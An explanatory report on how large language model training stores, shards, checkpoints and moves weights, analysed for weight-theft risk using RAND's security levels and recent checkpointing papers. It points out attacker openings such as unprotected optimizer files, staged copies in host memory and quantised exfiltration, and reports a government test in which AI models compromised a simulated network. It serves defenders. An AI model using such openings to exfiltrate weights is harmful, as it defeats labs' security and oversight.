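# Cluster schedulers, checkpoints and storage: who and what handles model weights during training

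## What does a training run store, and who has to be trusted with it?

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it writes in reply to any given text. To find their values, a company runs thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. During that time, each chip holds a piece of the weights, and the pieces continually cross the cluster's network. At intervals, the machines write everything out to files called checkpoints, so that the run can resume after a breakdown. A program called a cluster scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which machines take part and starts the job on each one.

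Anyone who copies the finished weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, explains that a rival needs chips, training data and algorithmic improvements to reproduce a model, while a thief needs only enough chips to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. These prices are several years old, but the gap between them is the reason to steal the weights. The thief also avoids any monitoring and usage limits the company imposes.

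RAND also pointed out that most uses of a finished model do not require free read access to its weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that releases no copies. This arrangement suits training poorly, because each step rewrites the weights and the software that does this normally works on them unencrypted. However, a training cluster is easier to isolate than a deployed model, because it has no customers to serve and can therefore do without a permanent online connection.

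### One training step

In each training step, an accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic, runs a batch of text through the model's layers. This forward pass produces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins with a new batch.

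Most large runs use an optimizer from the Adam family. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, give its update rule in this form:

W(t) = W(t−1) − lr · m / (√v + ε)

Here W is a weight, lr is the learning rate (the step size) and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The quantity m is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v makes the step smaller for weights with large, jumpy gradients. Adam therefore has to store two extra numbers, m and v, for every weight. Sun and colleagues warn that the updates can spike or turn noisy if a run restarts without them.

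There is one more copy to count. Accelerators work much faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, so the forward and backward passes use 16-bit weights. But many updates are too small for 16 bits to register. In the common bfloat16 format the next number above 1 is about 1.008, and an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 simply vanishes in the rounding. The optimizer therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, applies the updates there, and rounds the result to make the 16-bit version. Engineers call this mixed-precision training. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, add up the bytes:

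| What the run keeps | Bytes per parameter | For one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients (m) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients (v) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Sun and colleagues also find that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Gradients take up memory too, but each step computes new ones, so a checkpoint doesn't need to include them. The 14 bytes plus a record of the position in the data make up the training state, which is everything a run needs to resume exactly where it stopped.

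A thief needs far less, because the 2 TB of 16-bit weights are enough to run the model. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could transfer them in about 27 minutes. RAND rightly counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a transfer of a small file. But a thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could round the weights to four bits each, reducing the transfer to 0.5 TB.

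The master copy also contains the model, since rounding it produces the 16-bit weights. According to Sun and colleagues, training software typically saves the 16-bit weights in one consolidated, ready-to-use file, while each accelerator writes its share of the optimizer's data, including the master copy, to a separate file. Every checkpoint of this kind therefore contains the model twice. A lab that guards the model file closely but treats the optimizer files as scratch data leaves a complete second copy without the same protection.

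### Shards and replicas

Nobody trains a large model on one accelerator, because at 14 bytes per parameter the training state doesn't fit. Sun and colleagues used cards with 80 GB of memory. A model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, has a training state of 112 GB, which is already too large for one of those cards. A model with a trillion parameters would need 175 of them just to hold the state, with no room left for the computation. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer are needed, but the state still has to be split across them.

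Han and colleagues describe the usual ways of splitting a model. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among different accelerators, which compute their parts of the same layer at the same time. Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive layers to different machines, and each batch passes from one machine to the next. The part of the training state that one accelerator holds is its shard. A group of accelerators that together hold one full copy of the model is a replica.

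To train faster, a lab runs many replicas of the model in parallel, each on its own share of the data. After each backward pass, the replicas average their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical. This is called data parallelism, and on its own it would store the same 14 TB fifty times for fifty replicas. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) removes the duplication in stages. The first stage divides the optimizer's data among the replicas, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the weights. At the third stage, each accelerator permanently stores only a small shard. Just before it computes a layer, it gathers the missing shards from the other accelerators, then discards them after use.

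How a lab splits the model affects what a thief can get from one machine, which may be much more than the machine stores. Suppose a lab trains a trillion-parameter model with each matrix split eight ways and the layers divided into 16 pipeline stages, using one server of eight accelerators per stage. Each server then handles about 125 GB of 16-bit weights, and a thief who controls one server gets a sixteenth of the model. If the lab instead relied on ZeRO's third stage alone, each server would store a much smaller fraction, but the whole model would pass through its memory, layer by layer, in every step.

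Splitting the weights across servers gives less protection than it seems to, because the servers in a training cluster run the same software. An attacker who has to break into sixteen of them can normally use the same flaw each time.

### The machines and the programs

A host is a server that holds accelerators. It has an ordinary processor, its own memory, usually some local disks, and an operating system, nearly always Linux. A fast network such as InfiniBand links the hosts. They also use shared storage, which keeps data when the hosts stop. Han and colleagues name Lustre, a file system for supercomputers; Ceph, which spreads data over many storage servers; and Amazon's S3 cloud service. A training run can save checkpoints to local disks, shared storage, the same host's memory, or a neighbouring host's memory (peer memory). The scheduler runs on separate machines, and a small agent on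 every host starts and stops programs at its command.

Any of this software may contain mistakes. The trusted code base is all the code that could expose the weights if it were flawed or malicious. "Trusted" here means that the security of the weights depends on the code, whether or not the code is trustworthy.

Software has to be trusted with the weights if it handles them or controls machines that hold them. The programs that handle the weights include the training program, the accelerator's driver, the library that moves shards between accelerators, the host's operating system and the storage software that receives a checkpoint. Together with the devices in between, these form the data path. The control plane consists of programs that control the machines without handling the weights, such as the scheduler, the service that checks who may log in and the tool that installs software on the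 hosts. A scheduler agent with administrator rights can start any program on a host, including one that reads the training job's memory and sends the contents elsewhere, so a flaw in the scheduler can be as serious as one in the storage system.

The two groups call for different remedies. If the host encrypts a checkpoint before sending it, the storage servers receive only unreadable bytes, so their code can't expose the model. Encryption doesn't protect the model from a program that can start code on the host where the key is.

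### Why the amount of code matters

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill: amateurs; professional opportunists; criminal syndicates and insiders; routine operations by leading state agencies; and top-priority operations by the most capable states. It matches each category to a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to stop it. SL5 is meant to stop a state that has assigned a dedicated team with very large resources to one company. A separate document, the SL5 Standard, sets out the requirements for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. The pilot facilities it proposes would run finished models and leave pretraining, the long first phase of training, for later.

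RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes targeting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, which checkpoints can easily become. It also includes using zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker and the security community. No patch exists for a zero-day, so keeping software up to date is no defence. RAND's top category of attacker may hold a ready stock of them. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed a good deal about how feasible that is, and they generally agreed less about the most capable attackers than about weaker ones. But RAND has good reasons to lean towards caution. The national security experts among its interviewees mentioned that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. And a state that has already built a tool can reuse it at little extra cost, so the market price of a flaw overstates what a given theft would cost.

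A defender cannot list and fix all the flaws that an attacker like this might use, but can control how much code is in a position to do damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each component in the trusted code base has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker knows, can reach and can use to get the weights. If the components are independent, the chance that at least one of n has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23 percent for five components and 79 percent for thirty. Real components are neither independent nor equally exposed, and an attacker often has to get through several in a row, which helps the defender. Removing a component still lowers the risk, because its unknown flaws go along with its known ones.

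The amount of code involved is large. Nevo writes that leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, though the figure links to an article about Google's company-wide repository, and much of that code presumably never comes near a training run. The Linux kernel is a better example because it runs on practically every host. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Many of these will have been in drivers and features that a training host can leave out.

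AI now does much of the work of finding security vulnerabilities. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the network had been through threat modelling and a security design review, and that its builders had not deliberately added any vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours. The institute had first seen a model finish its easier range only in April, when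 Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network and responding. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than planned, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The disabled safeguards and extra access matter little when the concern is a state stealing weights, since a state could probably get both an unrestricted model and a first way in. The lack of defenders matters more, because an alert security team would have a good deal to notice during fifteen hours of experiments on a live training cluster.

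OpenAI treats breaking into a network and finding zero-days in widely used software as alternative routes to its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. Zero Energy is evidence for the network route. The nearest measurement for zero-days is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware by the security company Irregular. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" class.

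The most capable states could already pay for skilled people, so cheaper attacks change less for them than for everyone else, but they can probably now look for flaws in more software. A lab's in-house checkpoint loader or a little-used scheduler plug-in used to be protected partly because few experts would spend weeks studying it. At a few hundred dollars an attempt, that protection is mostly gone. Defenders can run the same models over their own code, and the kernel's thousand patches suggest that they do. But a single flaw they miss anywhere in the trusted code base can be enough for an attacker.

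## Why does a run keep saving its full state, and how often?

A training run saves its state mainly because machines fail, and a large run can't simply continue without the failed one. When an accelerator fails, the others in its replica are left waiting for its output, and soon the rest of the cluster is waiting for that replica's gradients. If the run uses ZeRO, the failed accelerator may also have held the only copy of its part of the optimizer state.

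After a failure, a run usually goes back to its last save. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at Meta's scale, where every machine, including the healthy ones, restarts from the last checkpoint. The library that moves data between accelerators needs a fixed list of members when it starts, so it has to set up all its connections again. That took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes at the larger scale, and the run must then repeat whatever it had computed since the save. Without saves, it would start again from random weights after each failure, and a run that fails several times a day would never finish.

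### How often large clusters break down

If one accelerator, together with its share of the surrounding server and network, fails on average once every L hours, a cluster of N accelerators has a failure every L/N hours on average. StorageNewsletter's *New MLPerf Storage v2.0 Benchmark Results Demonstrate the Critical Role of Storage*, a reprint of an announcement by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, uses 50,000 hours for L, or nearly six years. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators have a failure every half-hour on average, and a million have one every three minutes.

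The number of failures grows in proportion to the number of accelerators, N. MLCommons mistakenly describes this growth as exponential, though its own figures show proportional growth. The chance of getting through an hour with no failures does shrink exponentially, because it is one accelerator's chance raised to the power N.

The figure of 50,000 hours fits the best-known public record, from 2024. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, and MLCommons cites 419 unexpected interruptions in that time. That is one every 186 minutes, or one per 49,500 GPU-hours.

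Meta's later figures conflict. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine a day for the whole cluster, or roughly 40 percent fewer per GPU than in the Llama 3 run. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes. Yet in the same paper, Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. They call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is best treated as rough. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings and needs more network equipment to connect them, which may explain part of the difference.

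A run that fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart trains for 44 percent of the time. The useful share is slightly lower, because some of that time goes to repeating lost work. The 32,000-GPU job, by contrast, trained for 95 to 97 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues considered 44 percent unacceptable, and their system restarts only the replica that failed and restores it from a healthy one.

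Runs would still need to save their state even with better software, because hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job. GPU memory faults were the most common cause (23 percent), while software bugs accounted for 7 percent.

### The interval that wastes the least time

Frequent saves take up much of a run's time, but a run that saves too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure. A short calculation gives the best interval between saves.

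Let S be the time one save takes, assuming that training stops for it. Let T be the time between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving then takes up a fraction S/T of the run. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work. This happens once in every M, so the fraction of time lost is T/(2M). Together:

waste = S/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which means S/T² = 1/(2M), and therefore:

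T = √(2 × S × M)

Engineers call this Young's formula. It leaves out the time a restart takes, because that time is the same whatever the interval between saves. The formula assumes that failures come at random and that a save is short compared with the time between failures.

If a save takes 30 seconds and failures come every 186 minutes on average, as in the Llama 3 run, the interval between saves is √(2 × 0.5 × 186), or about 14 minutes. Saving and lost work then each waste 3.7 percent of the run, about 7 percent in total. With the same 30-second save but only 18 minutes between failures, the interval falls to about four minutes and the total waste rises to 24 percent. This is why operators of very large clusters care so much about how fast they can save.

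Waste also rises slowly as the interval between saves moves away from the optimum. If the 16,000-GPU run saved every 27 minutes instead of every 14, its waste would rise from 7.3 to 9.2 percent. A lab with a security reason to save half as often would lose about another 2 percent of its computing time.

### The MLCommons planning model

MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf Storage tests that storage makers use to compare their products, has published a model of how often a large run should save. As a rule of thumb, MLCommons assumes that a failure should destroy no more than 5 percent of the work done since the previous failure, which requires about 20 saves per failure. Using the Llama 3 failure rate, it calculates 155 saves a day for 16,000 accelerators, or one every 9.3 minutes, and 967 a day for 100,000 accelerators, or one every minute and a half. At 15 TB per checkpoint, the larger cluster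 would write over 14 petabytes a day.

The rule of thumb agrees reasonably well with Young's formula. MLCommons lets saving take up another 5 percent of the run, which allows 28 seconds per save at 16,000 accelerators. For a save of that length, the formula gives an interval of 13 minutes, compared with 9.3 under the rule of thumb, but the total waste is almost the same (7.1 percent compared with 7.5).

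At 100,000 accelerators the allowance shrinks to 4.4 seconds, and few storage systems can save that fast. In the 2026 tests reported in StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*, the fastest system took 17.74 seconds to save the largest model. Supercomputer storage can be faster. Zheng (2025), in *Beyond Throughput*, measured the storage of Aurora, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. When 4,096 GPUs write at once, the times for the model and optimizer files add up to about five seconds.

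In *Take a Break*, Mazzie (2026) expects 50 to 60 failures a day at 100,000 GPUs and recommends even more frequent saves, 2,000 to 2,500 a day, or one roughly every 40 seconds. A training step in Meta's system takes about 20 seconds, so this would mean saving after every second step. Mazzie works for Micron, which makes the kind of solid-state drives these saves would be written to.

MLCommons gives two sizes for its largest checkpoint, 15 TB in its description of the model and 18 TB in *Benchmark Suite Results*. The difference most likely comes from mixed units and rounding. In *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre*, Wilson and De Salvador list the simulated model's dimensions, which imply about 1.18 trillion parameters. At 14 bytes each, the checkpoint comes to 16.6 TB. Storage software often counts in gibibytes, which are 7 percent larger than gigabytes. The checkpoint is about 15,400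 gibibytes, so the 15 TB figure is probably a count in gibibytes with the wrong label. The smallest checkpoint has the same problem. MLCommons gives its size as 105 GB, while the storage engineer Glenn Lockwood gives 105 gibibytes for the same files in his notes, *MLPerf Storage*.

Rounding may account for the 18 TB figure, since StorageReview describes the model as having 1.25 trillion parameters, which would need 17.5 TB. The test seems to write the smaller checkpoint, because multiplying the speed and duration of the fastest save in 2026 gives about 15,600 gibibytes. The discrepancy hardly matters for planning, since 18 TB checkpoints would bring the daily total to 17 petabytes instead of 14.

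### What runs send to shared storage

Real runs send far fewer checkpoints to shared storage than these models suggest. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. In one run, which trained an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and typically took 3.6 minutes to write. At 14 bytes per parameter, that is about 11 TB per checkpoint and 400 TB a day, a small fraction of the 14 petabytes in the MLCommons model.

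Lockwood works for VAST Data, which sells the storage systems that received these checkpoints. The systems record only what reaches them, so VAST inferred from the pattern of writes which checkpoints belonged to the same run. It also estimated model sizes by assuming 14 bytes per parameter, and Lockwood puts the resulting error at about 15 percent. The checkpoint intervals don't depend on that assumption. The survey's conclusion that labs need less storage bandwidth than their GPUs' specifications suggest doesn't obviously serve VAST's commercial interest. However, the sample consists of VAST's cloud-provider customers, and a lab with its own storage may behave differently.

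Meta's practice is similar. In the system Salpekar and colleagues describe, the GPUs normally write their state to persistent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, since steps average about 20 seconds. Only one of the 10 to 20 replicas has to write the weights and the optimizer's data, because the others hold identical copies.

| Source | Run or cluster | Time between saves | Saves per day |
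|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, planning model | 16,000 accelerators | 9.3 minutes | 155 |
| MLCommons, planning model | 100,000 accelerators | 1.5 minutes | 967 |
| Mazzie, planning model | 100,000 GPUs | about 40 seconds | 2,000–2,500 |
| Lockwood, one observed run | 800 billion parameters | 40 minutes | 36 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, normal setting | designed for 100,000 GPUs | about 33 minutes | 43 |

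Meta's interval between checkpoints is longer than the 18 minutes between failures. This works because a replica that has broken down copies the latest state from a healthy replica, so the run needs the stored checkpoint only when the whole system has to restart. If the run could restart only from these checkpoints, it would get from one save to the next without a failure about one time in six, and it would spend most of its time repeating work.

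The runs in VAST's survey probably close the gap by saving often to the drives inside the training hosts, which is quick. According to Lockwood, they copy only some of these checkpoints to shared storage, while training continues. Most failures affect one GPU or one network link and leave the host's drives intact. In the Llama 3 run, only 5 percent of failures disabled a whole server. VAST can't observe the local saves, so that they save locally is a plausible inference.

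Lockwood's notes call the MLCommons test "wholly unrealistic" as a picture of production training because it leaves out background saving. Its 967 saves a day may be a fair estimate of how often a very large run should save, but most of those saves can stay inside the training hosts. Only a few dozen a day need to reach the storage servers.

A lab could reduce that number further, but the run would lose more training time, by an amount that depends on the size of the cluster. If failures come every 186 minutes and 5 percent of them destroy a host's local checkpoint, the run has to fall back on shared storage about once in 62 hours. With a stored checkpoint every 40 minutes, it loses 20 minutes of work on average each time, or half a percent of its time, and with one every two hours it would lose 1.6 percent. If failures come every 18 minutes, the run has to fall back on shared storage every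 six hours, and with a two-hour interval it would lose 17 percent of its time unless another host held a spare copy of the lost shards.

Writing fewer checkpoints would do little by itself to prevent theft, because an attacker inside the storage system needs only one complete checkpoint, whether the run saves 12 a day or 36. The low rate does make precautions easier. Encrypting or closely monitoring 400 TB a day is a much smaller job than handling 14 petabytes, and training can continue in the meantime.

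### Saves that have nothing to do with breakdowns

Labs also save checkpoints for other work. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, adapting a model to new tasks, and merging states from different points in a run. In such cases a run may save as often as every step. Some uses don't need the full training state. For example, testing a partly trained model takes only the 16-bit weights, and a file with just those weights is much smaller but equally useful to someone who steals it.

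Some errors go unnoticed at first, which is a reason to keep old checkpoints as well as new ones. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from invalid numbers or from silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip computes wrong results without reporting an error. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven hosts, and some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Any checkpoint saved after such a jump also contains the damage. To undo it, the lab needs a checkpoint from before the fault, which may by then be days old.

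## What path does a checkpoint take from the accelerator to durable storage?

A checkpoint begins as shards in the memory of the accelerators and ends as files on machines that keep running when the training job stops. Several programs handle it on the way, and most steps create another copy. The table lists, in order, all the steps a large run may use, though many runs skip some of them.

| Step | What does the work | How long the copy lasts |
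|---|---|---|
| Copy to host memory | Checkpoint library and accelerator driver | Until the write finishes, or until the next save overwrites it |
| Serialization into shard files | Checkpoint library or a helper process | Seconds to minutes |
| Write to local disk | The host's operating system | Until the run deletes it or someone wipes the disk |
| Copy to peer memory | Checkpoint library and network driver | Until a newer checkpoint is safe elsewhere |
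| Transfer to shared storage | Storage client on the host, then the storage servers | Until someone deletes it |
| Commit | One coordinating process | As long as the checkpoint (the index contains no weights) |
| Archiving | A copying tool or the storage service | Months or years |
| Deletion | A clean-up program | Remnants stay until new data overwrites them |

Common checkpoint libraries write weights unencrypted, so any program that can open the memory or file at one of these steps can read them. Disks and storage services often encrypt stored data but decrypt it for every authorised reader.

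### Out of the accelerator

The simplest way to save is to stop training until the files are on disk. Asynchronous saving shortens the stop. The training program copies its state from the accelerators to host memory and then resumes training, while another thread or process writes the copy to storage. For the checkpoint library in the PyTorch training framework, PyTorch's *reducing checkpointing times* reports that the copy to host memory takes 6 to 14 seconds with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Training can't continue during that copy because the next optimizer update would change the state partway through, leaving a checkpoint that mixes two steps. *Asynchronous Checkpointing*, a guide to Orbax, a similar library for the JAX framework, gives the same reason.

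*DataStates-LLM* removes most of the remaining wait. The training state changes only in the update at the end of a step, so the system starts the next step immediately and copies the state out during the forward and backward passes. If the copy is unfinished when the update is due, the system delays the update until the copy finishes. The AI company Reflection used the same method when training Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

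Asynchronous saving puts a second copy of the training state in host memory, and how long that copy lasts depends on whether the save is set to use pinned memory. Accelerators transfer data fastest into pinned memory, which the operating system does not move or swap out to disk. Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, explain that PyTorch releases an ordinary buffer as soon as the save finishes but keeps a pinned buffer for the next save. In the 800-billion-parameter run described earlier, writing a checkpoint took 3.6 minutes out of every 40, so an ordinary buffer would have held the state 9 percent of the time. A pinned buffer would have held it almost continuously, because the old contents stay until the next save overwrites them.

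PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* reference page (2022, updated July 2026) says the library's standard copying component uses pinned memory and shared memory by default. Several programs can open shared memory at once, which lets a separate process do the writing.

Some systems keep more than one old checkpoint. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a run that saves every 20 steps and, at step 100, still has the checkpoints from steps 60 and 80 in shared memory. If one process fails while copying the new checkpoint, the run restarts from the previous one without reading from disk. This is a sensible safeguard against damaged copies, and it leaves two complete, readable training states spread across the hosts.

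Reflection moved checkpoint writing into a separate service on each host. The service shares its buffers with the training program, so handing the data over doesn't create another copy, and a stuck storage system can't freeze the training. The service runs independently of the training job, so it can finish writing a checkpoint after the job has crashed. This helps with recovery, but it also means that if an operator stops a job because of a suspected break-in, the weights may still be in host memory or on their way to storage.

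The copy in host memory adds little risk from an attacker with full control of a host, who could read the weights from the accelerators anyway. It matters more when the attacker has only partial access, for instance through a monitoring tool that can read other processes' memory but can't use the accelerator driver. A crash report that includes the program's memory could also copy the staged shard to wherever the lab collects its logs.

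### Into shard files

Serialization turns the objects in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes that another program can load later. The weights need almost no conversion, since a tensor (a block of numbers) is already a continuous run of bytes. Only the small remainder, such as settings and the state of random number generators, needs real conversion. But PyTorch's older saving function processes everything together, which took about 22 percent of the saving time measured in *DataStates-LLM*.

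A single checkpoint becomes many files. The training framework DeepSpeed produced 156 files for a model with seven billion parameters on eight accelerators, with 13 GB of 16-bit weights and 82 GB of optimizer data. *DataStates-LLM* reserves a pinned buffer on each host (80 GB in the tests) and gathers all the shards from the host's four accelerators there. Background threads start sending a shard to shared storage before all of it has arrived from the accelerator. When the buffer is full, the next save waits for space.

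In the seven-billion-parameter test, one process took 0.6 seconds to copy its share to host memory and 3.8 seconds to write it to files, nearly all of it while training continued. DeepSpeed's default method took about 22 seconds and blocked training throughout. In tests with up to 256 accelerators and models of up to 70 billion parameters, the system shortened total training time by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 compared with TorchSnapshot, an earlier PyTorch library, and with the system's own 2024 version. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, because most of these runs saved after every step, far more often than is normally necessary in pretraining.

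The operating system can make its own copy of a checkpoint, in addition to any the checkpoint library makes. By default, Linux keeps recently written file data in spare memory, called the page cache, and storage servers have caches too. In *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested the O_DIRECT setting, which bypasses these caches. With a modern Linux interface for file access, writes became up to 4.8 times faster because the machine no longer copied everything twice. Small reads became slower, but Gossman and colleagues judged the setting the best overall choice for both reads and writes. A lab can therefore use O_DIRECT to avoid the page-cache copies and probably save time.

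Serialization can also bring the whole model together on one machine. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that saves both the full training state for recovery (923 GB) and the 16-bit weights in a standard format for testing and serving (about 225 GB). The original export program gathered all the 16-bit weights in one host's memory before writing them. The improved version passes the layers through a small set of buffers and cuts the time for a checkpoint step from 307 to 102 seconds. The host's memory no longer holds the complete model at once, but every layer still passes through it, so an attacker there could collect the model layer by layer. Letting each host write its own shards avoids this, but anyone who wants to use the model afterwards has to put the shards together.

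### Local disk, shared storage and the commit

The run in *FlashNext-RL* writes the full training state to the training host's local drive in about 70 seconds, with the accepted risk that replacing the host loses the checkpoint. Other runs send the data over the network to a shared system, either directly from host memory or after writing it to the local drive. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a variant in which separate processes write files into shared memory and upload threads send each file on as soon as it is complete.

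These files form a usable checkpoint only once all of them are confirmed to have arrived. In PyTorch's library, each process, normally one per accelerator, first lists what it will write, and a coordinating process merges the lists into a common plan. Each process then writes at least one file. When all have finished, the coordinator writes a small file called .metadata, which records where each piece of each tensor is and marks the checkpoint as successful.

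Han and colleagues use a similar method in TierCheck. Each process uploads its shards and then a completion marker, and the coordinator publishes a "committed" signal after checking that every marker is present. A recovering run ignores any checkpoint without this signal.

The commit keeps a run from loading a partial checkpoint, but it doesn't prevent theft, because the shards are readable as soon as they arrive. If a run crashes during an upload, the shards already uploaded stay in storage without an index, and a clean-up program that works from the list of committed checkpoints may miss them. The index helps a thief because PyTorch designed the format so that a run can save on one arrangement of machines and load on another, which means someone who copies the directory can open it without reproducing the lab's cluster.

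### Full, partial and differential checkpoints

A full checkpoint contains the entire training state. A differential checkpoint records only what has changed since an earlier one, so a run can write it much more often. To recover, the run loads the last full checkpoint, called the base, and applies the recorded changes in order.

TierCheck's differential checkpoints contain gradients, which the system captures and compresses after every step. For large tensors it aims to keep only the 1 percent of entries with the largest values, and for tensors with fewer than 100,000 entries it rounds each number to eight bits. To recover, the system feeds these gradients through the optimizer again. It must do this one step at a time, because Adam's running averages at each step depend on all earlier steps.

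Without its base, a differential checkpoint of this kind is nearly useless to a thief, because it contains no weights, only the direction in which some of them were about to move. The base is a complete model, and being 50 steps out of date hardly reduces its value. A lab with limited resources for protection should therefore use them on the bases. This reasoning doesn't apply to every scheme for making checkpoints smaller. Sun and colleagues save half of a model's layers in one checkpoint and the other half in the next, then merge the two. Training resumed from the merged state reached the same final loss as the original run, with scores mostly within about a point on standard tests and two to three points lower on a medical one. Each file contains the actual weights for half the model, and a thief could merge two consecutive files just as the lab does.

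### TierCheck: matching the copy to the failure

TierCheck (May 2026) starts from the fact that different failures destroy different copies. When only the training program crashes, the host's memory survives. A hardware failure usually takes out one host, including everything in its memory, but leaves the neighbouring host intact. A power cut in a whole rack (a cabinet of servers) destroys both. Han and colleagues therefore keep checkpoints in three tiers and recover from the fastest one that is left. They measured these recovery times for a model with 20 billion parameters:

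| Tier | Location | Failure it covers | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the same host | Software crash | 8.8 seconds |
| 2 | Memory of an adjacent host | Loss of one host | 18.4 seconds |
| 3 | Shared storage | Loss of a rack | 23.9 seconds |

The adjacent host is in the same rack because copying between racks would be slower and rack failures are rare. By default, TierCheck makes a new base every 50 steps and captures it in memory as PyTorch serializes it, so it can send the same bytes to all three tiers without first writing them to disk and reading them back. It sends the base to the adjacent host in chunks of at most 256 MiB, spread over many training steps to avoid interfering with training traffic.

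The hosts form a ring, and each stores its own shards and one neighbour's. This doubles what an attacker can take from a single host's memory. In the earlier example of a model split over 16 servers, an attacker would need every second server, eight in total, to get a complete base checkpoint.

TierCheck's rule for deleting old copies addresses the fact that hosts finish uploading at different times. Suppose a fast host finishes its part of a new base and immediately deletes the old one, together with the differentials that followed it, while other hosts are still uploading their parts. If the fast host then fails, the new base is incomplete in shared storage, and the run has to go back to the old base. Some of the differentials needed to bring that base up to date are gone, so the run loses up to a full interval of work.

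To prevent this, TierCheck keeps a cluster-wide marker, the watermark, showing the newest base that every host has finished writing to shared storage. The hosts delete older bases and differentials from their own and their neighbours' memory only when the watermark moves forward. Differentials in shared storage stay for one more interval, in case a replacement host needs them.

For the 20-billion-parameter model, the data in shared storage grew to 342 GiB between bases, briefly reached 570 GiB while the old and new bases coexisted, and fell back to 228 GiB after each clean-up. The differentials so added about 2.3 GiB per step, or 1 percent of a base. A system that kept every full checkpoint had accumulated 1,140 GiB after 100 steps. The rule limits the number of copies when everything works, but it gives recovery priority. If one host's upload stalls, the watermark stops advancing and the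 old copies stay in memory across the entire cluster.

Saving a differential after every step with TierCheck made training 10.7 to 15.1 percent slower than not saving at all on models with 40 billion parameters. If the slowdown is limited to 3.5 percent, TierCheck can save a 20-billion-parameter model every 5 steps, compared with every 11 or 12 for its two best competitors. But TierCheck mostly writes small differentials, while the others write full states. The comparison also uses the 2024 version of DataStates-LLM, and the January 2026 version saves 1.2 to 7 times faster.

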